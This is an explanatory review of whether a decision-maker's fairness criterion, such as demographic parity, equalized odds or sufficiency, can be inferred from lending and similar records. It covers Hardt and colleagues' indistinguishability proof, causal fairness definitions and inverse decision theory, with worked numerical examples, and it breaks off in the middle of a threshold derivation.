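# Can Observed Decisions Reveal Which Fairness Criterion a Decision-Maker Follows?

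## What the fairness criteria say and what an observer can see

A bank's lending records show who applied for a loan, who got one and which borrowers repaid. The bank may try to be fair between groups of applicants, such as men and women. Computer scientists, statisticians and philosophers have proposed many competing criteria for fairness, most of them equations that a set of decisions either meets or fails. *Fairness Definitions Explained* (Verma and Rubin, 2018) lists twenty. Can someone who reads the records work out which criterion the bank was trying to meet? The reader might be a regulator, a researcher or a computer program that has to learn the bank's policy from examples. The same question arises for judges who grant bail and universities that admit students.

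This section uses five variables. A is the protected attribute, the group membership that the fairness criteria concern, with values 1 and 0 for two groups. Y is the outcome that a correct decision would track, 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if not. D is the decision, 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. X is whatever else the bank knows about the applicant, and R is the bank's score, its estimate of the chance that Y = 1. P(D = 1 | A = 1) is the share of Group 1 that gets a loan.

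The table gives an invented file of 200 applicants. The bank's threshold is 0.5, so it approves the applicants in the top two rows and refuses those in the bottom two. Its scores are accurate. For example, of the 45 people in Group 1 with a score of 0.8, 36 repay, which is 80%. The table also shows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, which no real file contains.

| Score | Decision | Group 1: applicants | Group 1: repay | Group 0: applicants | Group 0: repay |
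|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Approve | 45 | 36 | 15 | 12 |
| 0.6 | Approve | 15 | 9 | 45 | 27 |
| 0.4 | Refuse | 35 | 14 | 25 | 10 |
| 0.2 | Refuse | 5 | 1 | 15 | 3 |
| Total | | 100 | 60 | 100 | 52 |

### Six criteria

Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | A = 1) = P(D = 1 | A = 0)

Demographic parity is appealing because neither group gets less than its share of the loans. The decisions in the table meet it, with 60 approvals per 100 applicants in each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a bank could also meet it by picking good risks in one group and bad risks in the other. And when the base rates (the share of each group that repays) differ, as they do here at 60% and 52%, demographic parity rules out lending to exactly the people who will repay.

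Hardt and his co-authors proposed two alternatives. Equal opportunity concerns only the people who would repay, and requires the same true positive rate in each group:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0)

The thought is that somebody who will pay the money back should have the same chance of getting it, whatever their group. In the table the bank funds 45 of the 60 repayers in Group 1 and 39 of the 52 in Group 0, which is 75% both times. Equalized odds extends the requirement to people who would default, so that the false positive rates match as well:

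P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = 0), for y = 0 and y = 1

The decisions in the table fail this criterion because the bank lends to 15 of the 40 defaulters in Group 1 (37.5%) and 21 of the 48 in Group 0 (about 44%). A policy that made no errors would always pass, but a bank that predicts well only for the majority would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry connects this focus on error rates with the idea that a decision-maker should care equally about each group.

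Predictive parity starts from the people who got loans and compares how many of them repay:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = 0)

Under predictive parity, approved applicants are equally likely to repay in either group. The decisions in the table don't satisfy it, because 75% of approved applicants repay in Group 1 and 65% in Group 0. The definition in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (Baer, Gilbert and Wells, 2019) also requires equal repayment rates among refused applicants. When base rates differ, a policy that approves some repayers and some defaulters cannot satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds.

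Sufficiency is the corresponding condition on the score:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 0), for every score r

Once the bank knows an applicant's score, the applicant's group gives no further information about repayment. Every row of the table meets this condition and the slightly stricter one that Baer and colleagues call calibration by group, which requires the shared repayment rate to equal the score. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Brian Hedden thinks calibration is necessary for fairness because without it the same score would be different evidence about different people.

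Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, introduced, is about single applicants and not about group rates:

P(D(A←a) = d | X = x, A = a) = P(D(A←a′) = d | X = x, A = a), for every decision d and every other group a′

D(A←a′) is the decision the applicant would have received as a member of group a′, with everything that group membership influences, perhaps neighbourhood, schooling or savings, changed accordingly. This matches a complaint that real applicants make, that they would have got the loan if they had been of another race. The table cannot show whether they are right, because it only counts what happened and not what would have happened to the same person in another group.

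### Satisfying a criterion and following it

Decisions satisfy a fairness criterion when its equation holds, but a decision-maker follows the criterion when they aim to satisfy it, and the equation does not include that aim. The invented bank satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and sufficiency without aiming at any of them. Its whole policy is to lend to anyone who is more likely than not to repay. It satisfies sufficiency because its scores are accurate, and its approval rates match across groups only because of who happened to apply.

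A classifier can also satisfy a fairness criterion by accident on real data. Verma and Rubin trained a standard classifier on the German Credit Dataset, which covers 1,000 loan applicants, and gave it no fairness goal. They compared how it treated married or divorced men with how it treated married or divorced women. It gave good ratings to 86% of the good risks in each group, so it satisfied equal opportunity. Among people with good ratings, 73% of the men and 74% of the women were good risks, which Verma and Rubin accept as predictive parity. It failed equalized odds because it gave good ratings to 70% of the men who were bad risks but only 55% of the women who were. It also failed demographic parity, because it gave good ratings to 81% of all the men and 75% of all the women.

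That last verdict depends on how much inequality one tolerates. Under the "four-fifths rule", a common yardstick for hiring tools in the United States, one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's, so 75 against 81 passes easily. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, warn that the four-fifths rule is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that such a crude test will flag harmless practices and miss suspect ones.

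A lender can also satisfy a criterion to disguise unequal treatment. In an example from Verma and Rubin, a lender gives a good rating to the same fraction of men and women, but chooses the men at random and chooses only the women with the most savings. Demographic parity holds even though the lender treats men and women differently.

A decision-maker can also aim at a criterion and miss it. A bank committed to equal opportunity must decide before it knows who will repay, so it can only equalise the true positive rates it predicts. If its predictions are worse for one group, the actual rates will differ. Poor records have a similar effect. Hardt (2017) cautions in *Intro to observational fairness criteria* that group membership is often unknown, misreported or inferred, and that the recorded outcome is often a poor proxy for the thing of interest. A bank that balances its approvals by recorded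 race may leave them unbalanced by actual race, and an observer with better records would then see a violation even though the bank meant to comply.

### When the data fix an answer

A reader who wants to infer the bank's aim may have too few decisions to go on. More decisions will help with that, but not with the worse problem of unidentifiability. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) defines a causal quantity as identifiable if any two models with the same causal structure and the same observable probabilities must agree on that quantity. If two such models can disagree, the quantity is unidentifiable, no matter how many decisions the reader observes.

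The same definition applies to aims. Suppose three banks each receive the same 200 applicants as before. The first uses a single threshold of 0.5. The second wants equal approval rates, so it approves the 60 applicants most likely to repay in each group. The third wants equal opportunity, so it approves applicants in each group, starting with those most likely to repay, until it expects to have funded three-quarters of the people in that group who would repay. All three approve the same 120 applicants and will keep agreeing as long as applicants arrive in these proportions, so a bank's aim is not identifiable from such a file.

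Now suppose that the scores of 20 members of Group 0 drop from 0.6 to 0.4. The bank with the single threshold approves 40 people in that group, the bank that wants equal approval rates still approves 60, and the bank that wants equal opportunity approves 62 or 63. An observer can now tell the three aims apart, provided they can assume that the scores are accurate and that each bank sticks to its target. Whether decisions reveal an aim always depends on assumptions like these and on the range of cases on record.

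### What different observers can check

An observer who sees only decisions and group membership can check demographic parity but none of the other five criteria.

An observer with repayment records can check predictive parity, since it concerns only people who got loans. Researchers call this comparison of repayment rates the outcome test, and it is easy to misread. In the table, the bank applies the same threshold to both groups, but approved members of Group 1 repay more often than approved members of Group 0 because Group 1 has more people well above the threshold. An observer could mistake this difference for evidence that the bank held Group 1 to a higher standard. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* points out that an outsider typically sees only the yes or no, whereas a test of sufficiency requires the score, which the bank has.

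Equal opportunity and equalized odds are harder to check, even for the bank, because they depend on whether refused applicants would have repaid. The bank turned away 15 people in Group 1 who would have repaid, but it can't know this because it only sees outcomes for the people it lends to. This is called the selective labels problem. A bank could avoid it by lending to a sample of applicants regardless of their scores, but such experiments are rare and raise ethical objections. The problem doesn't arise when people can label every case themselves, as they can when checking a program that detects harassment in online comments.

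All these criteria except counterfactual fairness are what Hardt and colleagues call oblivious: they depend only on the joint distribution of outcome, group and decision or score. If each of these has two possible values, eight counts are enough to check the criteria. This is useful because companies often keep their formulas secret. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending and that American courts use in bail and sentencing. According to Baer and colleagues, the journalists had the scores, race and criminal history of 11,575 defendants and knew whether each had reoffended, but they had neither the formula nor the exact features it used. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were much more likely than white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, replied that its scores were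 calibrated by race. The two findings are compatible, and we can't infer from either what Northpointe was aiming for when it built the tool.

An observer who also has the features can compare people with similar features. Makhlouf and colleagues recount that in 1973 the University of California at Berkeley admitted 44% of its male applicants and 34% of its female applicants, but the rates within departments were about the same. Comparing rates within departments checks conditional demographic parity, a variant that requires equal rates among people who share certain features. Somebody has to decide which features may count. With features and a statistical model, an outsider can also test for violations of sufficiency without seeing the score.

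An observer who sees the features still cannot tell from them what causes what. Makhlouf and colleagues invent a system for firing teachers and ask whether it is biased against those whose pupils start the year at a low level. It fires 5.8% of the teachers with low-starting classes and 5.8% of those with high-starting ones, but these equal rates hide a bias. The school's neighbourhood influences both the pupils' level and the firing, and in rich neighbourhoods the system fires a quarter of the few teachers with low-starting classes. Given these causal relations, one can calculate that it would fire 13% of teachers if all had low-starting classes and about 4.4% if all had high-starting ones.

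Checking for counterfactual fairness requires still more information, and even a correct causal diagram does not always settle whether a classifier satisfies it. Verma and Rubin say it is impossible to test an existing classifier against causal definitions. That seems right for an observer who has only the classifier and its record, but too strong for an observer willing to assume a full causal model, as Kusner and colleagues are.

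Finally, some observers can vary the cases that a decision-maker sees. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés that differed only in the name, and White-sounding names drew 50% more invitations to interview than Black-sounding ones. Verma and Rubin switched each applicant's recorded sex, and their classifier's decision changed for 8.8% of applicants. Tests like these show whether a decision-maker uses the protected attribute directly. They do not test counterfactual fairness, because they leave the rest of the résumé unchanged, and a person who had lived as a member of another group might have had a different résumé. An observer who controls the cases could also change more than names, for instance by sending the three banks the altered pool of applicants on which their decisions differ.

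Researchers disagree about how much of a decision-maker's aim an observer can recover. One view, based on a proof by Hardt and colleagues, is that no number of decisions and outcomes can identify the criterion. Another is that people reveal their criterion in the trade-offs they make while the outcome is still uncertain. A more optimistic view is that the criterion is a set of weights that an algorithm can learn from demonstrations, which are recorded decisions used as examples. Others hold that an observer has to choose test cases where the criteria call for different decisions, and see what the decision-maker does.

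## The view that decisions and outcomes cannot settle the question

Hardt and colleagues make the main argument for a negative answer by proving that two different scenarios can produce statistically identical records. In one, a bank that satisfies equalized odds ignores its applicants' group, and in the other it adjusts its scores according to group. An observer therefore cannot tell the scenarios apart by collecting more records.

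### The two scenarios

Both scenarios have two groups of equal size. To keep the formulas short, A and Y take the values 1 and −1 here instead of 1 and 0, so Y = −1 means the applicant defaults. B is the most accurate score the bank can build, and E is the most accurate score that satisfies equalized odds.

In Scenario I, group membership affects repayment directly:

P(Y = y | A = a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ay))

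About 88% of Group 1 repay and about 12% of Group −1. The bank knows two things about each applicant. X1 is a stand-in for group membership, such as the language the applicant speaks at home, and in this construction it simply equals A. X2 is a record of financial activity, which equals Y plus random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1:

X2 = Y + N(0, 1)

Whichever group people belong to, repayers' records are centred on 1 and defaulters' on −1. The record is noisy, so a bank that wants only accuracy will also use the group, and its best score is B = A + X2. Hardt and his co-authors say that this score seems to profile people. A bank that has to satisfy equalized odds does best with the record alone, so its best score is E = X2.

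In Scenario II, repayment depends only on wealth, X3:

P(Y = y | X3 = x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2yx))

Two equally wealthy people are equally likely to repay, whatever their group, but Group 1 is wealthier on average than Group −1. In Group 1, wealth is centred on 2 for 88% of people and on 0 for the other 12%. In Group −1, it is centred on −2 for 88% and on 0 for the other 12%. Each of these distributions has variance 1. The bank's best score is wealth itself, B = X3, which doesn't seem discriminatory. Yet it fails equalized odds, because repayers in Group 1 are richer on average than repayers in Group −1 and so get higher scores. To satisfy equalized odds, the bank has to subtract 1 from every score in Group 1 and add 1 to every score in Group −1, which gives E = X3 − A.

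| | Scenario I | Scenario II |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score, B | A + X2 (uses the group) | X3 (ignores the group) |
| Equalized-odds score, E | X2 (ignores the group) | X3 − A (corrects for the group) |

### Why the records are identical

An observer who knows every applicant's group, outcome and both scores knows the joint distribution of A, Y, B and E. One can build this distribution in four steps and check that the scenarios agree at each step.

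1. **The group.** Half the applicants belong to each group in both scenarios.
2. **The score B within each group.** In Scenario I, B is A + Y plus noise. A member of group a repays with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2a)), in which case B is normal with mean a + 1. Otherwise B is normal with mean a − 1. For Group 1 that means 88% centred on 2 and 12% centred on 0, which is exactly how wealth is distributed in Scenario II, where B is wealth.
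3. **Repayment, given the group and B.** In Scenario II the odds of repayment are e^(2B), and the group makes no further difference. In Scenario I the odds for a member of group a are e^(2a) before the bank looks at the record. By Bayes' rule, a record of x multiplies these odds by the ratio of two normal densities, one centred on 1 and the other on −1, and this ratio simplifies to e^(2x). The product is e^(2(a + x)), which is again e^(2B).
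4. **The score E.** In both scenarios E = B − A, so it adds nothing that could differ.

For example, suppose an applicant from each group has E = 0.5. The applicant from Group 1 has B = 1.5, so the odds of repayment are e^3, or about 20 to 1, a probability of 95%. The applicant from Group −1 has B = −0.5 and a 27% chance of repaying. The observer has the same numbers in both scenarios, even though the two applicants have the same financial record in Scenario I and one is much richer than the other in Scenario II.

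### What the bank might be doing

Suppose a bank lends to everyone with E above 0. In each group it approves 84% of the people who would repay and 16% of those who would default, so its decisions satisfy equalized odds. In Scenario I the bank can do this without knowing anyone's group, but in Scenario II it requires wealth above 1 from members of Group 1 and only above −1 from members of Group −1.

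People disagree about whether a bank should make such a correction. Hardt and colleagues compare it to affirmative action and defend it by arguing that it moves the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the bank, giving the bank a reason to improve its predictions. Critics object to setting different thresholds for different groups. Anyone who cares about this dispute needs to know which scenario the bank is in, but they cannot determine that from the records.

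The same problem arises for a bank that satisfies sufficiency instead. If it lends to everyone with B above 0, it gets 92% of its decisions right, compared with 84% for the bank that uses E. But it approves 98% of the repayers in Group 1 and only 50% of those in Group −1. This rule demands a better financial record from Group −1 in Scenario I, but holds everyone to the same standard of wealth in Scenario II. Any oblivious test that flags the bank in one scenario must flag it in the other.

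The proof concerns how the scores arise, not what the bank wants. Whether an observer could also infer the bank's aims depends on the scenario. If an observer somehow knew that they were in Scenario II and saw a bank using E, they could infer that the bank probably wants equal error rates or something close to them, because it is giving up accuracy to subtract something from wealth. In Scenario I, even knowing the scenario would not be enough. A bank that aims at equalized odds and a bank that refuses on principle to consider group membership, or stand-ins for it such as language, would both use the financial record alone.

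The problem does not depend on the convenient numbers. Equalized odds means that group membership is related to decisions only through the outcome, so any set of groups, outcomes and decisions that satisfies it could have come from some version of Scenario I. Similarly, the most accurate score always satisfies sufficiency, so that score could be a quantity that determines repayment by itself, as wealth does in Scenario II. The argument also sets aside the selective labels problem, which would make the observer's task harder.

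### Whether it helps to see the features

Hardt and colleagues argue that looking at what the bank knows about its applicants does little by itself to separate the scenarios. A single file can contain all three features, with X3 equal to X1 + X2 in every row, and fit both causal stories. X3 may determine repayment, with X2 being what remains after subtracting the group, X1, or X2 may reflect repayment, with X3 being just a sum someone calculated.

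The observer can make progress only by interpreting the columns or making causal assumptions about them. Someone who knows that X3 is wealth can argue that wealth helps people repay loans. That belief is reasonable, but it doesn't come from the data. Hardt and his co-authors wanted a criterion that would not depend on such judgements, which they regard as subjective.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues restate the problem in causal terms in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017). They call a feature "resolving" if group membership influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. In the Berkeley admissions case, department choice might be a resolving feature. A score shows unresolved discrimination if group membership influences it along a causal path that contains no resolving feature.

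This definition distinguishes the two scenarios. If we treat wealth as resolving, the score B is acceptable in Scenario II, where the group influences it only through wealth, but not in Scenario I, where the bank adds the group in directly. If we instead treat repayment as resolving, which Kilbertus and his co-authors describe as a causal analogue of equalized odds, E is acceptable in Scenario I but not in Scenario II, even though equalized odds itself holds in both.

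They prove that no criterion based on the joint distribution can, in general, determine whether either score shows unresolved discrimination, even when the observer has all the features and has already decided which ones are resolving. Two people who agree that wealth is a legitimate reason for refusing a loan, and who have the same complete file, can therefore still disagree about whether the bank discriminated.

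Kilbertus and colleagues also point out that the two scenarios could not produce the same data under faithfulness, an assumption that researchers often make when they infer causes from data. Faithfulness rules out causal influences that cancel each other exactly. In Scenario II, the group influences E both through wealth and through the bank's correction, and these two influences cancel among people with the same outcome. Baer and colleagues note that exact cancellation is unusual unless someone has constructed the variables to produce it. A bank that aims at equalized odds constructs its score to do this, which is why Kilbertus and colleagues say that violations of faithfulness arise naturally when people design predictors. An observer who assumes faithfulness here is therefore assuming that nobody corrected the scores, which is what the observer was trying to find out.

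The order of events may be a better way to separate the scenarios. In Scenario I the financial record is an effect of the outcome, but a bank sees an applicant's record before the applicant repays anything. Baer and colleagues argue that features usually come before the outcome and help to cause it, so situations like Scenario I are rare. They try to construct a realistic one, in which an advertiser wants to show a programming job to programmers and knows who has visited stackexchange.com. Being a programmer leads people to visit the site, so the visits are an effect of the outcome. But they concede that a real advertiser would probably record who clicked on the advertisement rather than who was a programmer, and then equalized odds would no longer hold.

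A defender of Scenario I could say that past records and future repayment both reflect a lasting trait, such as reliability. But as the advertising example shows, equalized odds would then hold only if repayment measured that trait perfectly, and people also default because they fall ill or lose their jobs. If a real lending file satisfied equalized odds exactly despite different base rates, deliberate correction would therefore be the more plausible explanation. This concedes a lot to the optimists, but it relies on knowledge about how lending works, as Hardt and his co-authors said any such conclusion would have to.

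### When the observer knows the exact rule

The argument still holds when an observer knows exactly how the decision-maker turns features into decisions. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) studies cases where some features can justify a disparity. For example, an employer might need to rely on a coding test even if one sex does better on it. The paper's proof uses two situations like the following, in which a program decides who sees an advertisement for a software job. Each row of the table describes a quarter of the people.

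| Sex | Coding test | Sees the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Man | High | Yes |
| Man | Low | No |
| Woman | High | No |
| Woman | Low | Yes |

If the test measures skill, the program hides the job advertisement from skilled women and shows it to unskilled ones. Demographic parity holds, because half of each sex sees the advertisement, but the program is plainly unfair to skilled women. If instead the test is so badly biased that skilled women get low results and unskilled women get high ones, the program corrects the error and shows the advertisement to every skilled person and nobody else. The table is the same in both situations, so an observer can read the program's whole rule from it and still not know whether the program is shutting out skilled women or correcting a bad test.

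Dutta and her co-authors list six properties that a measure of unjustified disparity should have. For instance, the measure should be zero when the protected attribute has no causal influence on the decision, and above zero when an employer hides a job from skilled women. They conclude from their two situations that no measure based only on the data can have all six properties.

A test that exactly reverses women's results is far-fetched, but a more ordinary bias can also mislead an observer. In another of their examples, an employer hires people purely for their ability, which is either 0 or 1 and which it learns from samples of their code. Applicants also take a coding test, whose result equals their ability plus a bonus point for one group, say men. Among the people who scored 1, the women all have ability 1 and are hired, while the men all have ability 0 and are not. An observer who compares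 men and women with the same test result will wrongly conclude that the employer strongly favours women.

### What an observer can still learn

An observer with complete records can still check which oblivious criteria a bank's decisions satisfy, whatever the bank intends. The bank that lends to everyone with E above 0 satisfies equalized odds in both scenarios. It fails demographic parity because it approves 76% of Group 1 and 24% of Group −1. It also fails predictive parity, because 98% of the people it approves in Group 1 repay, compared with 42% in Group −1. The proof therefore does not show that demographic parity and equalized odds are indistinguishable. They often call for different decisions, as they did when Hardt and colleagues applied them to real credit scores.

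With causal assumptions, an observer can test more. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, compare four definitions of fair admissions:

- Within each department, men and women have the same admission rate.
- Sex has no direct causal effect on admission.
- If one could set applicants' sex and department, changing their sex would leave the admission rate the same.
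- No individual's result would change if one changed that person's sex and kept the department fixed.

The definitions are not equivalent. If a department tossed a coin for each applicant and admitted men on heads and women on tails, it would admit both sexes at equal rates, but changing an applicant's sex would change the decision. Assuming that no hidden factor influences more than one of sex, department choice and admission, Bhadane and his co-authors prove that the four definitions permit exactly the same observable data, so one test, which compares admission rates within departments, works for all four. A university that fails the test violates every definition, but if it passes, the data cannot show which of the four it meets, let alone which it was trying to meet.

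Even that much depends on the assumption about hidden factors. In response to the original Berkeley analysis, the statistician William Kruskal objected that comparisons within departments mislead if an unrecorded factor affects both where people apply and whether they get in. Bhadane and colleagues also give a test that allows for such a factor. It checks inequalities that the data must obey if sex has no direct effect on admission. A violation shows a direct effect, but data that obey the inequalities do not rule one out.

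An observer who sees only decisions and outcomes cannot tell why a criterion holds. A decision-maker might satisfy equalized odds by ignoring the group or by correcting for it. Dutta and colleagues describe another possibility, copying a biased employer. Suppose an employer once scored applicants by adding a fair coding test to an aptitude test that gave one sex an extra point and was not essential to the job. A program that reproduces those scores perfectly will satisfy equalized odds if the old scores count as the correct outcomes, because it makes no errors for anyone.

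## The view that trade-offs under uncertainty reveal the criterion

A bank that cannot be sure who will repay risks funding people who default if it lends freely, and turning away people who would have repaid if it lends cautiously. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, argue that an observer can learn from such choices how a decision-maker weighs one mistake against the other. They call the approach inverse decision theory, a name they take from earlier work on doctors' treatment decisions. The observer has to know, for every case on record, the probability q that Y = 1 given what the decision-maker saw. The observer can then recover the decision-maker's threshold and ask which fairness criterion, if any, would explain a higher threshold for one group than for another.

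### How borderline cases reveal a threshold

Suppose a false positive (a loan to someone who defaults) costs the bank c, and a false negative (a refusal to someone who would have repaid) costs it 1 − c. Lending to an applicant with probability q of repaying has an expected cost of c(1 − q), and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − c)q. Lending is the cheaper choice when

q ≥ c

The bank's best threshold is therefore c, the relative cost of a false positive. Making the two costs add up to 1 loses no generality, because Laidlaw and Russell prove that any costs and benefits attached to the four combinations of decision and outcome can be reduced to a single c, as long as the right decision is always better than the wrong one. For example, a bank that earns $2,000 when a borrower repays and loses $3,000 when one defaults has c = 3,000/5,000 = 0.6.

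To find c, the observer looks for the score at which the decision-maker switches from refusing applicants to approving them. The bank in the first section's table refuses applicants who score 0.4 and approves those who score 0.6, so its c lies between those scores. Decisions on a few applicants who score 0.45 or 0.55 would narrow that range, but more applicants with the table's four scores would not, even if there were a million of them.

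Laidlaw and Russell work out how many decisions the observer needs. Let p_c measure how common borderline cases are, so that a share of at least p_c × ε of all applicants have a q within ε above c, and at least as many have a q within ε below it. To estimate c to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to see m decisions, where

m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

and log is the natural logarithm. The proof is short. The estimate can be off by more than ε only if the sample contains nobody from the strip just above c or nobody from the strip just below it. Each applicant has a chance of at least p_c ε of landing in the upper strip, so the chance that all m applicants miss it is at most (1 − p_c ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−m p_c ε). With m as large as the formula requires, this is at most δ/2. The same goes for the lower strip, so the total risk is at most δ.

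If applicants' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to place c within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If borderline cases are ten times rarer, it takes 738. No other method could do much better. Laidlaw and Russell prove that with fewer than log(1/(2δ)) / (8 p_c ε) decisions, any method has more than a δ chance of missing c by ε or more on some problem.

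When no case is uncertain, the observer cannot find c, however many decisions they see. Suppose one bank has c = 0.5 − ε, another has c = 0.5 + ε, and every applicant is certain either to repay or to default. Both banks lend to everyone who will repay and nobody who will default, so their records are identical, and any method of estimating c must treat them alike. For at least one of the banks, the estimate will be on the wrong side of 0.5 at least half the time, and will then be off by at least ε.

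Laidlaw and Russell illustrate this with a government that can quarantine travellers. Its decision about a traveller who has some symptoms and no test result reveals a good deal about how it weighs freedom against public health. Its decision about a traveller cleared by a perfectly accurate test reveals nothing about this, because nobody would quarantine that traveller. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the wider field of inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour, had expected uncertainty to make their task harder.

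### Imperfect decision-makers

So far we have assumed that the decision-maker makes the best possible use of the available information. Laidlaw and Russell relax this assumption with the example of an emergency doctor deciding whom to treat for a heart attack. If the doctor is too rushed to look at anything but blood pressure and heart rate, and the observer knows this, the observer can replace q with the probability of a heart attack given those two readings alone. The same formula then gives the number of decisions needed. The result covers any restricted way of deciding, provided that raising c never turns a decision not to treat into a decision to treat.

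It is harder if the observer doesn't know which readings the doctor uses. Ignoring some slowly growing factors, the number of decisions that suffices is then proportional to

(α/ε + 1/ε²) × (d + log(1/δ)) / p_c

Here d measures how varied the doctor's possible rules are, and α limits how quickly the different ways of deciding can diverge as c changes. Because of the 1/ε² term, halving the error can take four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. Laidlaw and Russell show that some problems require this many, and that without a limit like α it may be impossible to find c.

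Assuming that the doctor is nearly optimal is not enough to reveal c. If few patients are borderline, a doctor with c = 0.55 who carelessly treats everyone above 0.45 will make few extra mistakes, and will treat exactly the same patients as a careful doctor with c = 0.45. To distinguish the two, an observer also needs to know how the doctor goes wrong. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that people minimise expected loss, and they acknowledge that real people often handle probabilities differently.

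### One threshold for each group

To extend the method to fairness, the observer splits the decisions by group and estimates a threshold for each, c0 for Group 0 and c1 for Group 1. Laidlaw and Russell write that if the thresholds differ, one might conclude that the decision-maker is discriminating, as when a doctor demands stronger evidence before treating patients without insurance.

They offer this comparison as a test of sufficiency. They define a set of decisions as satisfying sufficiency if it amounts to applying one cutoff to some score that satisfies sufficiency. If c0 = c1, the decisions pass, because q is such a score. The test compares the thresholds rather than the repayment rates of the people above them, so it avoids infra-marginality, the problem that makes the outcome test easy to misread.

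Laidlaw and Russell also state the converse, that the decisions fail sufficiency if c0 and c1 differ and some applicants fall between them. This is not always true. Their proof treats people above a given cutoff as equally likely to repay whichever group they belong to, which need not hold when risk is distributed differently in the two groups. Here is a counterexample:

| | Values of q (in equal shares) | Threshold | Approved who repay | Refused who would repay |
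|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.4 | 70% | 30% |
| Group 1 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.6 | 70% | 30% |

A crude score that gives 0.7 to everyone the bank approves and 0.3 to everyone it refuses satisfies sufficiency, and applying a single cutoff to that score reproduces the bank's decisions. The decisions therefore satisfy sufficiency too, even though the bank refuses applicants in Group 1 at levels of risk that it accepts in Group 0. So unequal thresholds don't by themselves show that a bank violates sufficiency.

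Even the claim that a bank demands a higher chance of repayment from one group depends on what information the bank used. In Scenario I of the proof by Hardt and colleagues, a bank lends to everyone whose financial record is above 0. If the observer assumes that the bank used all the information it had, including group membership, the inferred thresholds are an 88% chance of repayment for Group 1 and 12% for Group −1. If the observer assumes that the bank used only the financial record, there is a single threshold of 50%. The bank appears to correct heavily for group under the first assumption and to ignore group under the second. Inverse decision theory replaces the missing causal knowledge with an assumption about how the bank decides, so it does not get around the proof.

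### What unequal thresholds could mean

Suppose the observer finds that c0 is lower than c1, and has good reason to think that the bank has accurate beliefs and uses all its information. In Laidlaw and Russell's extension, the bank gives each mistake a weight, so unequal thresholds must mean that it weighs mistakes differently in the two groups. But a bank might instead weigh mistakes equally and also care about a gap between the groups, which depends on all its decisions together.

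Much of the research on fair algorithms concerns the best policy for someone who wants both accuracy and fairness. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, studied the detention of defendants before trial. Without a fairness constraint, the best policy is to detain everyone whose risk of violent crime exceeds a single threshold. Under demographic parity, the best policy is to detain the riskiest people in each group, which generally requires thresholds that differ between groups. Requiring equal false positive rates also leads to one threshold per group, but the values differ from those under demographic parity. When risk varies continuously, each of these policies is essentially the only best one.

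Corbett-Davies and colleagues think the same principles apply to people who follow structured rules. *Enhancing the Accuracy and Fairness of Human Decision Making* (2018) goes further and models human decision-makers as having a threshold for each group. An algorithm can learn these thresholds as it assigns cases to the decision-makers.

Knowing that the thresholds differ does little to identify the criterion. Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove in *Fairness vs Performance* that group-specific thresholds are the best policy for a wide range of aims, including partial equality and helping the worst-off group. Different thresholds also don't show that the decision-maker used group membership. In one of their examples, an algorithm without access to group membership still produces different thresholds because other features stand in for it.

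Predictive parity can produce a more distinctive pattern of decisions. According to *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022), the best policy under this criterion is sometimes to approve the people *below* a threshold in one group. This is because if a bank approves everyone above a threshold, the share of them who repay is at least the group's base rate. So when matching the other group requires a lower share, the bank has to turn away that group's safest applicants. An observer who saw this could conclude that the bank was not trading accuracy against demographic parity or equal opportunity, since the best policy for those aims always favours the safer applicants in each group.

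### Two penalties and their thresholds

Going further requires the values of the thresholds. Let π0 and π1 be the two groups' shares of all applicants, and p0 and p1 their base rates. Suppose the bank minimises the average cost of its mistakes plus a penalty of λ times the gap between the groups. The larger λ is, the more accuracy the bank will give up to narrow the gap. The formulas below follow from a general result in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024). Working backwards from a bank's thresholds to its aims is this reference's own derivation. It assumes that the gap keeps its sign, with Group 1 still ahead after the bank's adjustments.

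Take the demographic-parity gap first, which is Group 1's approval rate minus Group 0's. If there are N applicants, approving one more person with probability q changes the average cost of mistakes by (c − q)/N. If that person belongs to Group 1, which has Nπ1 members, the gap grows by 1/(Nπ1) and the penalty by λ/(Nπ1). Approval is worthwhile only if q is large enough to outweigh both. For someone in Group 0 the gap shrinks instead, so the bank can accept a lower q. The thresholds are

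c0 = c − λ/π0 and c1 = c + λ/π1

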